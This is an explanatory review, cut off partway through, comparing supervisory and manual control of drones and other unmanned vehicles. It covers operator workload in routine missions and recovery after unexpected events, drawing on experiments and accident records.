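# Supervisory control and manual control of unmanned vehicles: workload in normal operation and recovery when the situation becomes uncertain

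## What is supervisory control, and how does it differ from manual control?

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle, ship or submersible with no crew aboard. A person still controls it, in one of two main ways. Under manual control, the operator commands the vehicle's motion continuously, for example with joysticks. Engineers call this teleoperation when the operator works from a distance, through cameras and a radio or cable link. Under supervisory control, the operator sets goals, plans or waypoints (points along a route), a computer carries them out, and the operator monitors the result and intervenes when necessary. Supervisory control usually makes routine missions easier. It is less clear whether it also makes emergencies harder to handle, which depends a good deal on how the operator and the computer divided the work.

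### One drone, two sets of controls

Engineer Mary Cummings's laboratory at Duke University built supervisory and manual control interfaces for a small indoor drone. Both run on a tablet, and Duke's *Interface Overview* shows the tools available to the operator.

The manual screen shows the drone's live camera picture in the centre and a joystick on either side. The left stick changes altitude and turns the drone, and the right stick moves it forwards, backwards or sideways. A small map in the corner shows its position and heading. To fly down a corridor and through a door, the operator watches the picture, corrects when the drone drifts towards a wall, overshoots slightly and corrects again. The operator constantly makes small decisions about how close to fly to the wall, how fast to enter the turn and when to stop.

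A map of the building takes up most of the supervisory screen. The operator presses on it to place a waypoint, sets the waypoint's altitude, and places the next one; red lines join them in order. One button then sends the drone along the route. Others make it take off to a height of one metre, pause where it is, or land. The operator now decides which way to go, how high to fly and whether the route still makes sense, with time to spare between decisions. But the operator usually has no camera view. To get one, the operator has to open an "inspection mode", which replaces the map with the live picture and brings back the two joysticks.

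So the supervisory interface includes manual control, and the manual interface includes some automation. When the operator pushes the right stick sideways, for example, software works out how far to tilt the aircraft. The difference is that under manual control, a person has to keep commanding the motion for the vehicle to get anywhere.

### Which part of the job the computer takes

A control loop is a cycle of comparing what a machine is doing with what it should be doing and correcting the difference. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, describe three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft stable and moving as commanded. The middle loop is navigation, which means reaching waypoints, arriving on time and staying out of no-fly zones. The outermost is mission management, where the tasks are watching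 the sensors, interpreting what they pick up and deciding what to do about it. A person or an automated system must also check the vehicle's health, and a busy operator tends to do that only now and then.

The outer loops depend on the inner ones. A drone has to stay in the air to follow a route, and it has to follow the route to reach what it was sent to inspect. An operator who flies by hand must therefore attend first to the aircraft's motion and give the route and the mission whatever attention remains. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues attribute many crashes of the Predator, a US military drone, to violations of this order of priority, though they do not examine the accidents individually.

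With joysticks, the operator of the Duke drone closes all three loops. With waypoints, the computer takes over the motion loop and follows the route, while the operator still chooses the route and handles the entire mission loop. This division is sensible because an autopilot avoids two human limitations. Cummings (2014) points out in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that people find it very hard to hold focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes and that their muscles respond with a lag of about half a second.

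### The supervisor's five functions

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), divided the supervisor's work into five functions. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, give them in the order in which they usually occur. Applied to the drone in the building, they look like this:

1. Plan: study the map and choose a route before the drone leaves.
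2. Teach: turn the plan into instructions that the computer can execute, in this case waypoints and altitudes.
3. Monitor: watch whether the drone does what the plan requires.
4. Intervene: pause the flight, move a waypoint or take the joysticks.
5. Learn: notice, say, that the drone passes close to corners, and place the waypoints further out next time.

The cycle may repeat many times in one mission, and careless planning or teaching leaves more monitoring and intervening to do later.

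*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) gives an earlier list with one more entry, discovering that the computer has failed or has finished its task. The shorter list includes this in monitoring, which unfortunately makes an important step easy to miss. A manual operator using joysticks is already watching and correcting when trouble starts, but a supervisor has to notice the trouble, work out what it is, and then choose between giving the computer a new instruction and taking over from it.

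### Delay, the Moon and the sea bed

The idea of supervisory control did not come from drones. William Ferrell and Sheridan introduced it in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, an article in IEEE Spectrum (1967), and their main concern was a mechanical arm at the far end of a very long radio link. A person on Earth who works an arm on the Moon sees the result of each movement about 2.6 seconds after commanding it. Operators who face such a delay fall into a habit of moving a little, waiting for the picture to catch up, and moving again. The method is accurate, but every move costs one full delay, so the total time for a job is roughly

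T = T₀ + N × d

where T₀ is the time the job would take with no delay, N is the number of separate moves and d is the delay there and back. A job of twenty moves would lose 52 seconds on the Moon. On Mars, where d is never less than 188 seconds, the same job would lose more than an hour.

Nobody can shorten the delay d, so Ferrell and Sheridan proposed reducing N, the number of times the operator has to wait. If a computer beside the arm can use its own sensors to complete a larger piece of the task, the operator sends fewer, more comprehensive commands and waits less often. Ferrell and Sheridan kept a person in the system because no machine of the period could handle a task that its designers had not specified in detail. Even a little human direction can greatly reduce the computer's search, as in their example of a gripper that has to move one block past another. Treated as a single problem,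 with ten positions along each axis, the job has two million possible states to search. If the operator tells the computer to shift the obstructing block first, each of the two resulting searches covers only 20,000 states.

Ferrell and Sheridan did not think supervisory control was always best. They expected manual control to be quickest when the delay was short, though they based this on a sketched curve, not measurements. They also expected supervisory control to lose its saving in communication when something went wrong, since fixing a complex system may require a lot of exchange between operator and machine. Their main argument for supervisory control hardly applies to a drone in the next room, which has almost no delay. The case for supervisory control there has to rest on the possibility that the operator has other things to attend to, which they mention more briefly.

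Researchers also applied supervisory control to undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of submersibles and their mechanical arms for search, recovery and manipulation. Murky water obscured the camera picture, the arms of the time were clumsy compared with a diver's hands, and many tasks could not be programmed in advance because they differed on every dive. No robot could do such work alone, so a computer that handled the repeatable parts under a person's direction seemed the practical compromise. With one MIT system of the late 1970s, an operator could guide an arm through unscrewing a nut, save the sequence, and repeat it on another nut by pressing a button.

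### Shared control

Shared control lies between manual and supervisory control: the operator and the computer act on the same controls at the same time. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), in *Telerobotics*, give examples from surgery. A robot can add the movement of a beating heart to the surgeon's hand movements, so that the surgeon works as if the heart were still. Software can also make a control stick resist when the surgeon strays from a chosen line, as a ruler guides a pencil. The equivalent for vehicles would be a drone that slows down near a wall while its operator is still pushing the stick forward.

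Sharing control differs from trading it, which means passing it between the person and the computer. In the Duke drone, the supervisor takes control from the computer by opening inspection mode, and the computer takes it back when the flight plan resumes. The difference matters in an emergency because a trade takes time and the operator may make it at a bad moment. Shared control involves no handover, but it can leave the operator unsure whose command the vehicle is following. Niemeyer and colleagues note that many systems contain parts of all three arrangements.

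### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's undersea report also contained a ten-point scale of automation, which describes how much of a decision the computer makes and how much say the operator keeps. Researchers have used versions of the scale ever since.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the operator decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
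| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the operator vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the operator |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the operator |

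Under management by consent (level 5), the computer acts only if the operator approves, whereas under management by exception (level 6), it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. The US Army's Patriot missile system had both modes. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, report that crews had about fifteen seconds to reject the computer's decision to fire in the automatic mode. In 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

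A single number, even an average, cannot describe a whole vehicle, however. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scheme in 2000 so that designers could set a separate level for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings complained that engineering students who hear of a "level five" go away and design to level five. A real mission, she said, uses several levels at once, and they change with the function and the phase of flight. The Duke drone is an example. Its operator chooses the route with no suggestions from the computer, which is level 1, while the computer keeps the aircraft steady without asking anyone, which is somewhere near the top of the scale. In inspection mode, most of the steering moves back towards the bottom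 of the scale.

### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

Cummings prefers to order tasks by the kind of thinking they demand. She starts from three kinds of behaviour that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen distinguished and adds a fourth.

Skill-based behaviour is practised, almost automatic correction of error, as when a pilot holds an altitude. Rule-based behaviour is picking the right procedure and following it, as when an engine light comes on and the pilot finds the page in the manual. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from a mental model of the situation when no procedure settles what to do. Cummings's example is the captain of US Airways Flight 1549, who lost engine power over New York in 2009 and had to choose between a nearby airport and the Hudson River. Expertise comes from using knowledge under very different and uncertain conditions, so by this definition a pilot who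 has dealt with many failures is more of an expert than one with the same hours and no failures.

Uncertainty tends to rise along this ordering, and Cummings argues that automation gets harder as it does. Skill-based tasks are the best candidates for automation, rule-based tasks are possible candidates if designers have tested the rules well, and tasks that require expertise under high uncertainty are the hardest to automate. In 2014 she wrote that computers could not yet do knowledge-based reasoning, but AI systems now do a great deal of it. Her point that automation depends on good information has held up better. Even a simple skill is hard to automate if the sensors are poor, and an excellent route planner will send a drone into a collapsed corridor if its data don't show the collapse.

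### How researchers measure workload, awareness and recovery

Workload is the demand that a task places on the operator. The usual questionnaire for measuring it is NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the experimenter combines the six ratings into one score. Researchers can also measure workload by adding a second task. Chen and colleagues describe a simulation in which people answered communications while they diagnosed faults; slow or missed answers suggest that the main task is using up attention. Researchers also record physical signals such as heart rate, which are noisy and vary widely between people.

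Workload and performance are best interpreted together, because performance scores alone can miss the effect of automation. In an MIT simulation that Ferrell and Sheridan report, operators tried to move a block from one hole to another with as few commands as possible, and could hand parts of the job to automatic routines. At first the routines did not reduce the total, because people did worse on the part they still did by hand. They had used the help to make the job easier rather than to improve their score.

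Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The best-known test, SAGAT (the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique), freezes a simulation while the experimenter questions the operator about it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan note that the interruptions may disturb the task and that people who expect questions may behave differently. Operators can instead rate their own awareness, but someone who has missed a warning does not know it, and such ratings probably measure people's judgement of themselves more than their awareness.

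Recovery time runs from an unexpected event until the vehicle is again safe and under a workable plan. Experimenters often have to use a proxy. In one test, an explosion changes the building during the mission. Duke University's *Experimental Overview* lists the time the drone takes to return to its starting point, which combines the time spent thinking of a new route with the time spent flying it. Crashes need to be counted separately, because otherwise a quick but reckless operator would appear to recover well.

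The time a supervisor takes also needs a baseline, which can be either supervisory control in normal conditions or manual control in the same conditions. A supervisor may take longer after an explosion than in a calm run and still be as quick as someone using joysticks after the same explosion. In her talk to the National Academies, Cummings reported that in a small experiment, supervisory control could slow things down as uncertainty grew, but no more than manual control did.

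### Three kinds of uncertainty

Cummings calls a situation uncertain when nobody can determine it precisely, often because information is missing or degraded. She separates sources of uncertainty outside the system, such as birds near an airport, from those inside it, such as a failing sensor or an inconsistent operator. For studying recovery, it is more useful to separate changes in the environment, automation faults and poor information, because each leaves the operator with different means of recovering.

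When the environment changes, the plan is wrong but the automation still works. For example, if rubble blocks a corridor, a drone can hover while its operator draws a new route. Similarly, when a bird strike made Flight 1549's plan unusable, the aircraft's computers kept trimming it and calculating the best glide speed, so the captain was free to decide where to land.

An automation fault takes that help away. The autopilot may stop following a good route, and the operator may have to go back to flying by hand at short notice. Faults also take up the operator's attention before they do any damage. When the automatic routines in the MIT block-moving simulation contained bugs, operators kept calling up the display to check that the system was still working.

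When information is poor or conflicting, the operator cannot be sure whether either the plan or the automation is at fault. In 2009, ice in the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 gave the pilots false readings, and the aircraft crashed after they failed to make sense of them. Patriot missile crews had similar difficulty with false targets that appeared on their screens when other batteries were operating nearby. Extra time helps in such cases only if the operator can use it to get better information.

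An experiment with a blocked corridor is therefore weak evidence about a failed autopilot, and even weaker evidence about a misleading display. Outside the laboratory, the operator does not know at first which of these problems has occurred. A drone that stops halfway down a corridor may have been blocked by rubble, lost track of its position or received a false reading, and all three look the same on the map.

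## How much does supervisory control help when everything goes to plan?

When a mission goes to plan, supervisory control usually lowers the operator's workload and sometimes gets the job done faster. The reduction in workload ranged from about eight points on a questionnaire in one experiment to nearly forty in another. Much of that difference probably comes from how much of the mission the computer handles besides steering.

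### Searching two rooms with a drone

The largest gain comes from a study at Graz University of Technology in Austria, *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* (Isop et al., 2019). Twenty students and researchers used a small drone to search two connected rooms as fast as they could. They had to find 19 markers representing hazards, a mannequin representing a victim, and an opening the drone could safely fly through. Each person did this once with a joypad and once with a supervisory interface. The experimenters varied the order of the interfaces and moved the objects between runs so that nobody could just remember where things were.

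With the joypad, participants flew the drone themselves, though software handled take-off and landing and kept the aircraft steady. With the supervisory interface, the drone explored on its own, built a map and recognised the objects it passed. The screen added a simple diagram of the rooms and what the drone had found in them. The operator could click on the diagram to make the drone circle a room, inspect an object more closely or fly through a chosen opening, but could not take over the steering. Isop and colleagues deliberately left this out to avoid suddenly handing a difficult flying task to an unprepared person.

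| Mean result | Joypad | Supervisory interface |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 200.1 s | 103.7 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 50.7 | 11.8 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 8) | 6.7 | 3.65 |
| Accuracy of control, as rated by participants (1 to 8) | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Comfort (1 to 8) | 5.25 | 7.45 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The supervisory runs also varied less, with a standard deviation of 13.7 seconds against 30.6 for the manual runs. Participants felt much less in control of the drone in the supervisory runs, but they rated its control as more accurate.

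The time saving may be overstated because the two conditions used different rules for ending a run. A supervisory run ended when the software had detected every object, so a marker only had to pass in front of the camera, even if the participant did not notice it. A joypad run ended when the participant told the experimenter that they had found everything. With 21 objects to find, this difference could easily account for a good part of the 96 seconds.

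The display also changed along with the autonomy. People with joypads might have searched faster if they had also had the room diagram, and Isop and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two influences needs further research. The mean workload score of 11.8 out of 100 is extremely low, which suggests that many participants mostly watched. The experiment therefore compares searching a building with overseeing a machine that searches it, which is a much bigger change than swapping joysticks for waypoints on the Duke drone.

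The test conditions also favored the automation. A motion-capture system in the laboratory gave the drone its position, and the wireless link was short and strong. Three further participants had to stop because of technical problems, and the averages exclude them. Isop and colleagues say their approach is valid only if the drone handles all the low-level flying without failure. It seems safe to conclude that the supervisory interface made this search easier and faster. The search time was halved with one drone in one laboratory, and the reduction could be larger or smaller with today's software.

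### Driving a robot through a simulated town

A US Army simulation separates steering from the rest of the job much better. Chen, Drexler and colleagues (2008), in *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaisance Mission*, tested 64 students from the University of Central Florida and the US Military Academy. Each student took a ground robot through four missions of up to 20 minutes, looking for enemy soldiers among civilians. The student drove with a joystick in two missions, and in the other two the robot followed a planned route by itself and paused at four checkpoints.

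The experimenters varied help with target recognition independently. In half of the missions, software scanned each checkpoint and listed the people it found. Some students also had to watch battery gauges, listen for their call sign on the radio, or do both, because a soldier operating a robot would usually have other tasks.

Workload scores averaged about 59 across the groups when students drove the robot and about 51 when it followed its route. The difference was larger with the recognition software (58 versus 48) than without it (60 versus 54), probably because students without the software had to drive the robot into position at each checkpoint even when it had got there by itself.

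The experimenters paused each mission four times to ask questions that tested the students' situation awareness. The students answered significantly better when the robot drove itself. Chen, Drexler and colleagues suggest that manual driving drew attention away from the surroundings.

But the students found about 87% of the targets at the checkpoints under both arrangements. Between checkpoints, students who rated themselves good at controlling their attention spotted more threats when they drove, while those who rated themselves poor at it spotted more when the robot drove. Heart-rate measurements showed no difference between the arrangements, although an average over a whole mission may be too coarse to pick up short bursts of effort. Overall, when the robot drove, the students worked less hard and knew more about what was going on, but did not do the main job any better. The MIT operators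 had similarly used automatic routines to make block-moving easier.

Another Army experiment did find a difference in how many targets participants detected. In *Human-robot interaction in the context of simulated route reconnaissance missions*, Chen, Durlach and colleagues (2008) gave participants a teleoperated ground robot, a semi-autonomous ground robot and a semi-autonomous aircraft, separately and together. Participants detected the fewest targets when they had only the teleoperated robot, probably because driving it remotely took so much of their attention.

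That fits the idea that driving and looking interfere with each other, though oddly, the other simulation showed no overall difference even for threats along the route. When participants supervised all three vehicles at once, they missed more targets and were less likely to finish in time than with one semi-autonomous vehicle.

### Landing by hand and landing automatically

Military drones offer some evidence from outside the laboratory, because crews landed some types by hand while computers landed others. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers Army drone accidents between March 1989 and April 2004. A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Army's Hunter using a control box like those used for model aircraft. The smaller Shadow took off from a launcher and landed automatically.

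Human factors played a part in 15 of the 32 Hunter accidents (47%) but only 5 of the 24 Shadow accidents (21%). Seven of those 15 involved the pilot's difficulties in landing, and three involved errors on take-off. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, explains that the task is awkward because left and right on the control box are the reverse of what the pilot sees when the aircraft flies towards the pilot. The Navy's Pioneer was controlled the same way, and landing difficulties accounted for 68% of its human-factors accidents.

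These figures are shares of accidents, not accident rates. If a fleet's engines fail constantly, human error will account for a small share of its accidents even if the crews fly badly. Such shares are also unstable. According to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, human error's share of Shadow mishaps later rose from 17% in one three-year period to 40% in the next, fiscal years 2019 to 2021, although the aircraft had automatic landing in both.

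The available accident rates per flight hour are not closely comparable. Figures in C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) work out at 54 Shadow mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in 2011, 76 in 2014 and 38 in 2017. The Army's larger Gray Eagle also takes off and lands automatically, according to *MQ-1C Gray Eagle UAS* (2012) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. It had about 20 mishaps per 100,000 hours in 2016 and 16 in 2017. The U.S. Air Force's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time* gives 3.23 losses per 100,000 hours for the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk together.

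We can't conclude from these figures that landing by hand is safer. The Air Force figure counts losses and includes the Global Hawk, which lands itself, whereas the Army figures include much less serious damage. Many accidents also had nothing to do with landing. Engine problems appear to have caused at least 11 of the 35 most serious Gray Eagle accidents from 2011 to 2017, and seven involved a lost radio link.

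The Pentagon's outgoing acquisition chief, John Young, made the opposite argument in 2009. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009) reported that he blamed the Air Force for needless crashes because it had not paid for automatic landing on the Predator. His spokesman later corrected the numbers. According to the hobbyist site DIY Drones, the Air Force had lost 65 of the 195 Predators it had bought since 1994, and about 15% of the total had accidents during landing. If that means 15% of the losses, even a perfect landing system would have saved about ten aircraft in fifteen years.

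A reply in Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that no automatic landing system was available for the Predator because the Global Hawk's was too heavy. The Air Force used qualified pilots, who flew most of each mission by satellite from the United States and handed control to a crew near the runway for landing, while the Army used specially trained enlisted operators who stayed with the troops. Weather and airfields also mattered. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) describes trouble with strong crosswinds in Afghanistan, where a Predator crew could not simply divert to a better-placed runway nearby.

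The records do support the claim that automatic landing removes accidents in which a pilot pushes the stick the wrong way. It can also introduce new kinds of accident, as in two cases where the software worked as its designers had intended. Williams (2006) describes a Navy Fire Scout helicopter that was hovering at 500 feet when damaged antennas gave it an altitude reading of two feet. When commanded to land, it descended two feet, registered a landing and shut down its engine. In the other case, a Global Hawk ran off a runway because its planning software had set a taxi speed of 155 knots.

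### Where the relief comes from

Supervisory control most obviously reduces the need for continuous corrections. In *Managing workload in human–robot interaction*, a review of experiments, Prewett, Johnson and colleagues (2010) distinguish perceiving a situation from responding to it. They expect automation to relieve mainly the responding. Driving through a camera requires both. Waypoints remove most of the steering and some of the watching, but somebody still has to look for the targets. This fits the Army simulation, where automatic driving lowered workload and the recognition software lowered it further.

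Supervisory control also tolerates signal delay, which first made it attractive for work on the Moon. In the studies that Prewett and colleagues reviewed, delay generally made operators slower and more prone to error. Isop and colleagues cite a 1966 experiment in which people found it essentially impossible to adapt their movements to delays as short as 0.3 seconds. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, delay was one of the leading contributors to landing accidents when crews in the United States landed the Predator manually over a long link, and moving those crews closer helped.

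This advantage may be small over short distances. Chen, Durlach and colleagues added a quarter-second delay to their teleoperated robot and found no significant effect on the number of targets detected, although the delay did affect how participants rated the system.

Some of the attention that the operator no longer needs for steering goes to the surroundings, as the better awareness scores in the Army simulation indicate. Some of it goes to the automation. In a NASA report, *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017) note that a supervisor has to monitor the automation, manage it and work out what has gone wrong when it behaves strangely. These demands can sometimes exceed those of manual control. If the automation needs very little attention, the operator may attend to something other than the automation or the surroundings.

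### When there is too little to do

Most experiments last minutes, but real drone missions can last 8 to 12 hours. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, an MIT master's thesis supervised by Cummings, Hart (2010) tested what people do during long, dull missions. Participants sat in groups of three, and each person supervised a separate team of four simulated vehicles for four hours. They had to search for targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only four targets appeared in the whole session. Participants had snacks, magazines, internet access and one another's company. Software failures spoiled the data from nine of the 39 participants, leaving 30.

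The mission required participants to do something only 1.9% of the time, not counting monitoring. They were busy 11.4% of the time because they made extra plans and ordered extra searches. Hart prompted them to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group, but all three groups were about equally busy.

The task did not hold the operators' attention. Video recordings showed them focused on the screen 34% of the time, watching it while doing something else 22% of the time, and paying it no attention the other 44%. Focused attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

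Participants who paid more attention tended to do better, although the correlation was only marginally significant. Busier participants were better at finding targets and destroying hostile ones, but their vehicles were worse at tracking targets already found. The computer handled most of the tracking, and Hart thinks the extra instructions interrupted it. Giving a bored supervisor more to do would therefore not clearly improve overall performance.

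Hart also compared these scores with those from an earlier experiment on the same system, in which operators were busy 30 to 70% of the time. The low-workload missions produced both the best and the worst results. More than a third of participants destroyed every hostile target, which nobody had done in the busier experiment, but five destroyed none. The comparison is loose because the earlier missions lasted ten minutes and had five hostile targets instead of two. The low-workload experiment also had no manual control condition, so we can't tell whether joysticks would have kept people more alert or just tired them out.

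The best performer sat in a silent room and focused on the screen 75% of the time. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant, but looked back at his mission about 42 times an hour. The woman he was arguing with turned to a project on her laptop whenever he looked away, and did not make the top eight.

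## What happens when the situation suddenly changes?

There is much less evidence about emergencies than about routine missions, and it is easy to misread. For example, Cummings summarized a small experiment for the National Academies by saying that supervisory control helped under normal circumstances but could slow things down in a simulated accident, "though not worse than with manual control".

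A supervisor can lose more time to an accident than a manual operator and still finish sooner, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a manual operator needs 100 seconds to bring a drone out of a building on a normal day and 130 seconds after an accident, while a supervisor needs 60 and 110. The accident delays the supervisor by 50 seconds and the manual operator by only 30, so the supervisor's lead shrinks from 40 seconds to 20. An employer who knew only the supervisor's two times might blame the automation for the slowdown and switch to manual control, which would make recovery from the next accident even slower.

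Cummings did not report that supervisors did worse than manual operators after the same accident. But this is weak evidence too, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference, and the proceedings don't include recovery times, the number of participants or a margin of error. Cummings also said that people need help to work through uncertain situations, which is sensible advice whichever group recovers faster.

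### An explosion in the reactor building

Cummings did not name the experiment, but it was probably one that her Humans and Autonomy Lab at Duke ran with the US Office of Naval Research. That experiment compared supervisory with manual control, included a simulated accident, and led to a master's thesis in the same year as the workshop proceedings. This link is an inference, and she may have meant other flights.

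In the scenario described in Duke University's overview, an earthquake has partly destroyed a nuclear reactor, and nobody knows how well the building still contains the radioactive material. The participant flies a small drone through a mock-up of the building to a control panel, reads the reactor's state on the panel, and flies the drone back to where it took off. A map shows the walls, hallways and doors.

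Once the participant has read the panel, an explosion sounds and the experimenters change several features of the building. The drone can no longer leave the way it came in. The participant has to find out what has changed, using only the tablet, and work out another route.

The experimenters assigned each participant to one of three groups:

- The manual group trained on the manual interface and flew the mission with it.
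- The dual-trained group trained on both interfaces and flew the mission with the supervisory one.
- The supervisory-only group trained on the supervisory interface and flew the mission with it.

The experimenters planned to recruit 36 people from the university, or twelve per group if the groups were equal. They recorded how long the drone took to reach the panel, whether the participant read it correctly, how long the drone took to return, and any crash that prevented a safe return. They offered a $100 gift certificate for the fastest trip in and out with a correct reading. The prize was a reasonable way to motivate students, but it rewarded haste more than a real reactor inspection would.

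The training was fairly thorough for a laboratory study. According to the Humans and Autonomy Lab's *Training Overview*, it had six modules with multiple-choice tests, and most also had a practice flight. Participants flew around a barrel at a height of 1.5 metres and counted coloured shapes on a panel. For the final test they had to steer through two gates, one centred about 0.9 metres above the floor and the other about 0.6, and could retry until they passed. The instructions warned them that the walls might not match the map perfectly.

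One module, on emergencies, covered the limits of the drone's autonomy and how to find and avoid obstacles with the camera. The lab's list appears to mark this module and the one on navigation as not applicable to the supervisory-only group, although it also describes participants as completing all six. If that group skipped both, it was less prepared for the explosion than the other two groups.

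### Who got the drone out

In the main published account, *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training* (2019), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that people using the supervisory interface tended to complete the mission more often than people using the manual one, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is consistent with Cummings's description, "not worse".

*The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy*, Kim's 2018 Duke master's thesis, reports more confidently that the supervisory-only group outperformed the manual group, as expected. Kim also co-wrote the 2019 article, and the thesis describes the same three groups, so the two works almost certainly analyse the same flights. They should count as one result, and the article's more cautious version is safer to rely on.

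The dual-trained group did poorly after the explosion. The lab had predicted that it would do better than the supervisory-only group, because joystick practice would help if a drone needed finer handling. Kim concludes that extra training can damage existing skills as well as add new ones. The thesis lists mode confusion, a misunderstanding of what the automation is currently doing, among its keywords.

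Zhou and colleagues looked for the reason in the order of people's actions. They used hidden Markov models, which treat visible actions, such as placing a waypoint or opening the camera view, as signs of a hidden state, such as planning or inspecting. A model estimates how likely an operator is to move from one state to another and which actions go with each state. According to these models, the dual-trained people were worse at choosing the right control action at the right time than those trained only as supervisors.

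This result needs some caution because a few unusual flights could easily shape the model of a group as small as twelve. Haibei Zhu, who co-wrote the article, later concluded from a large set of video game records that at least 30 sequences of actions are needed to represent a population's strategies (*Development and Comparison of Operator Strategy Models*, 2021). If each person at Duke contributed one sequence, a group of twelve would fall well short of that number, though the number may differ between a game and a drone mission.

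The dual-trained group's poor performance also complicates the comparison between supervisory and manual control. That group and the supervisory-only group both flew with the supervisory interface, and combining them makes supervisory control look worse than it does in Kim's comparison of the supervisory-only group with the manual group. The lab's three advance hypotheses do not settle which comparison should count, because none of them was about how supervisors and manual operators would compare after the explosion. One was that supervisors would do better than manual operators in normal conditions, and the other two were about how the two ways of training supervisors would compare.

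### How hard a test was it?

The explosion came just after the participant had read the control panel, and this timing matters a good deal. Reading the panel required the camera, which supervisors had only in inspection mode, where they also had joysticks. So when the accident happened, the supervisors had probably just been looking through the drone's camera with manual controls at hand, much like the manual group. They had not spent an hour watching an icon move across a map, the situation that worries most critics of automation.

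The supervisors could also keep using the joysticks afterwards. Duke University's description of the interface allows for several ways out of the building: a supervisor could draw a new route on the map, fly the whole way in inspection mode, or look around with the camera and then return to waypoints. We can't tell which of these a person chose from whether they completed the mission. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an interface that offers both kinds of control than about waypoints alone. That may be more useful in practice, since few designers would want to leave the joysticks out.

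Mission completion is also a rough measure of recovery, because a drone can crash on the way in, before anything unexpected happens, or return safely after a slow recovery.

The return times are more directly relevant to recovery, but the route out differed from the route in and may have been longer or had tighter turns. The fair comparison is between supervisors and manual operators on the way out, because both groups faced the same altered building.

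Finally, everyone at Duke heard the explosion, so hardly anyone had to notice the problem unaided. A supervisor who plans new routes well may still be slow to notice that the old one has failed.

### Noticing a failure

Williams (2012) studied this in an experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*. In it, 32 people, half of them pilots of ordinary aircraft, flew a simulated unmanned aircraft for about 40 minutes. In the more automated condition, the aircraft followed waypoints by itself. In the less automated condition, the operator clicked buttons to set each new heading and altitude, which an autopilot then held.

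In the second condition, which Williams calls "manual", the operators did not command the aircraft's motion continuously. The experiment therefore compared two degrees of supervisory control, and we can't infer from it how people with joysticks would have done.

Each flight contained four failures, some of the engine and some of the heading control. The level of automation had no significant effect on how people responded to engine failures, although Williams had expected those with more automation to become complacent and respond more slowly. People with more automation did report less time pressure.

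Sound had a clearer effect. A quarter of the people without an alarm or engine noise failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds, whereas everyone with both sounds responded in time. The alarm made no such difference for heading failures, and may even have made people wait longer to respond. Three of the eight pilots without sound saw the aircraft drifting off its heading and pressed the recovery button before any warning appeared, but none of the pilots with sound did. Some participants noticed the drift but waited with the cursor over the button until the warning came.

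These failures were easier to handle than most real ones. Williams had told people which failures might occur, and they could fix each one by pressing a single button. Forty minutes may also have been too short for attention to slip, though Williams cites earlier research that found complacency after twenty. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that more automation always slows people down, but nobody in it had to take over a moving vehicle and steer it out of danger.

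### Driving a crawler on the sea bed

A simulation at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands did require that, and it had a proper manual condition. In the master's thesis *Haptic Shared Control in Deep Sea Mining* (Wang, 2014), twelve male students drove a simulated 16-ton mining vehicle along a marked path on the sea bed. The vehicle ran on two tracks, like a tank, and had a top speed of 1 metre per second. The driver had a joystick for each track and steered by running one track more slowly than the other.

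Each student drove the route three times, once under each of these arrangements, and Wang varied the order:

- Under manual control, the student set the speed of both tracks throughout.
- Under haptic shared control ("haptic" means relating to touch), the student also held the joysticks, but motors in them pushed towards the positions the computer preferred.
- Under supervisory control, the computer drove at full speed. The student could take over by pulling either joystick back past a threshold, and hand control back by returning to the path and pushing both joysticks forward.

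Twelve ditches appeared on the screen along the route, each about seven seconds before the vehicle would reach it. The computer could not avoid them, and Wang told the students so. At the same time, the students did a second task on another screen. Eight red markers appeared in new positions every four seconds, and the student pressed a button to indicate whether more than four were inside a circle.

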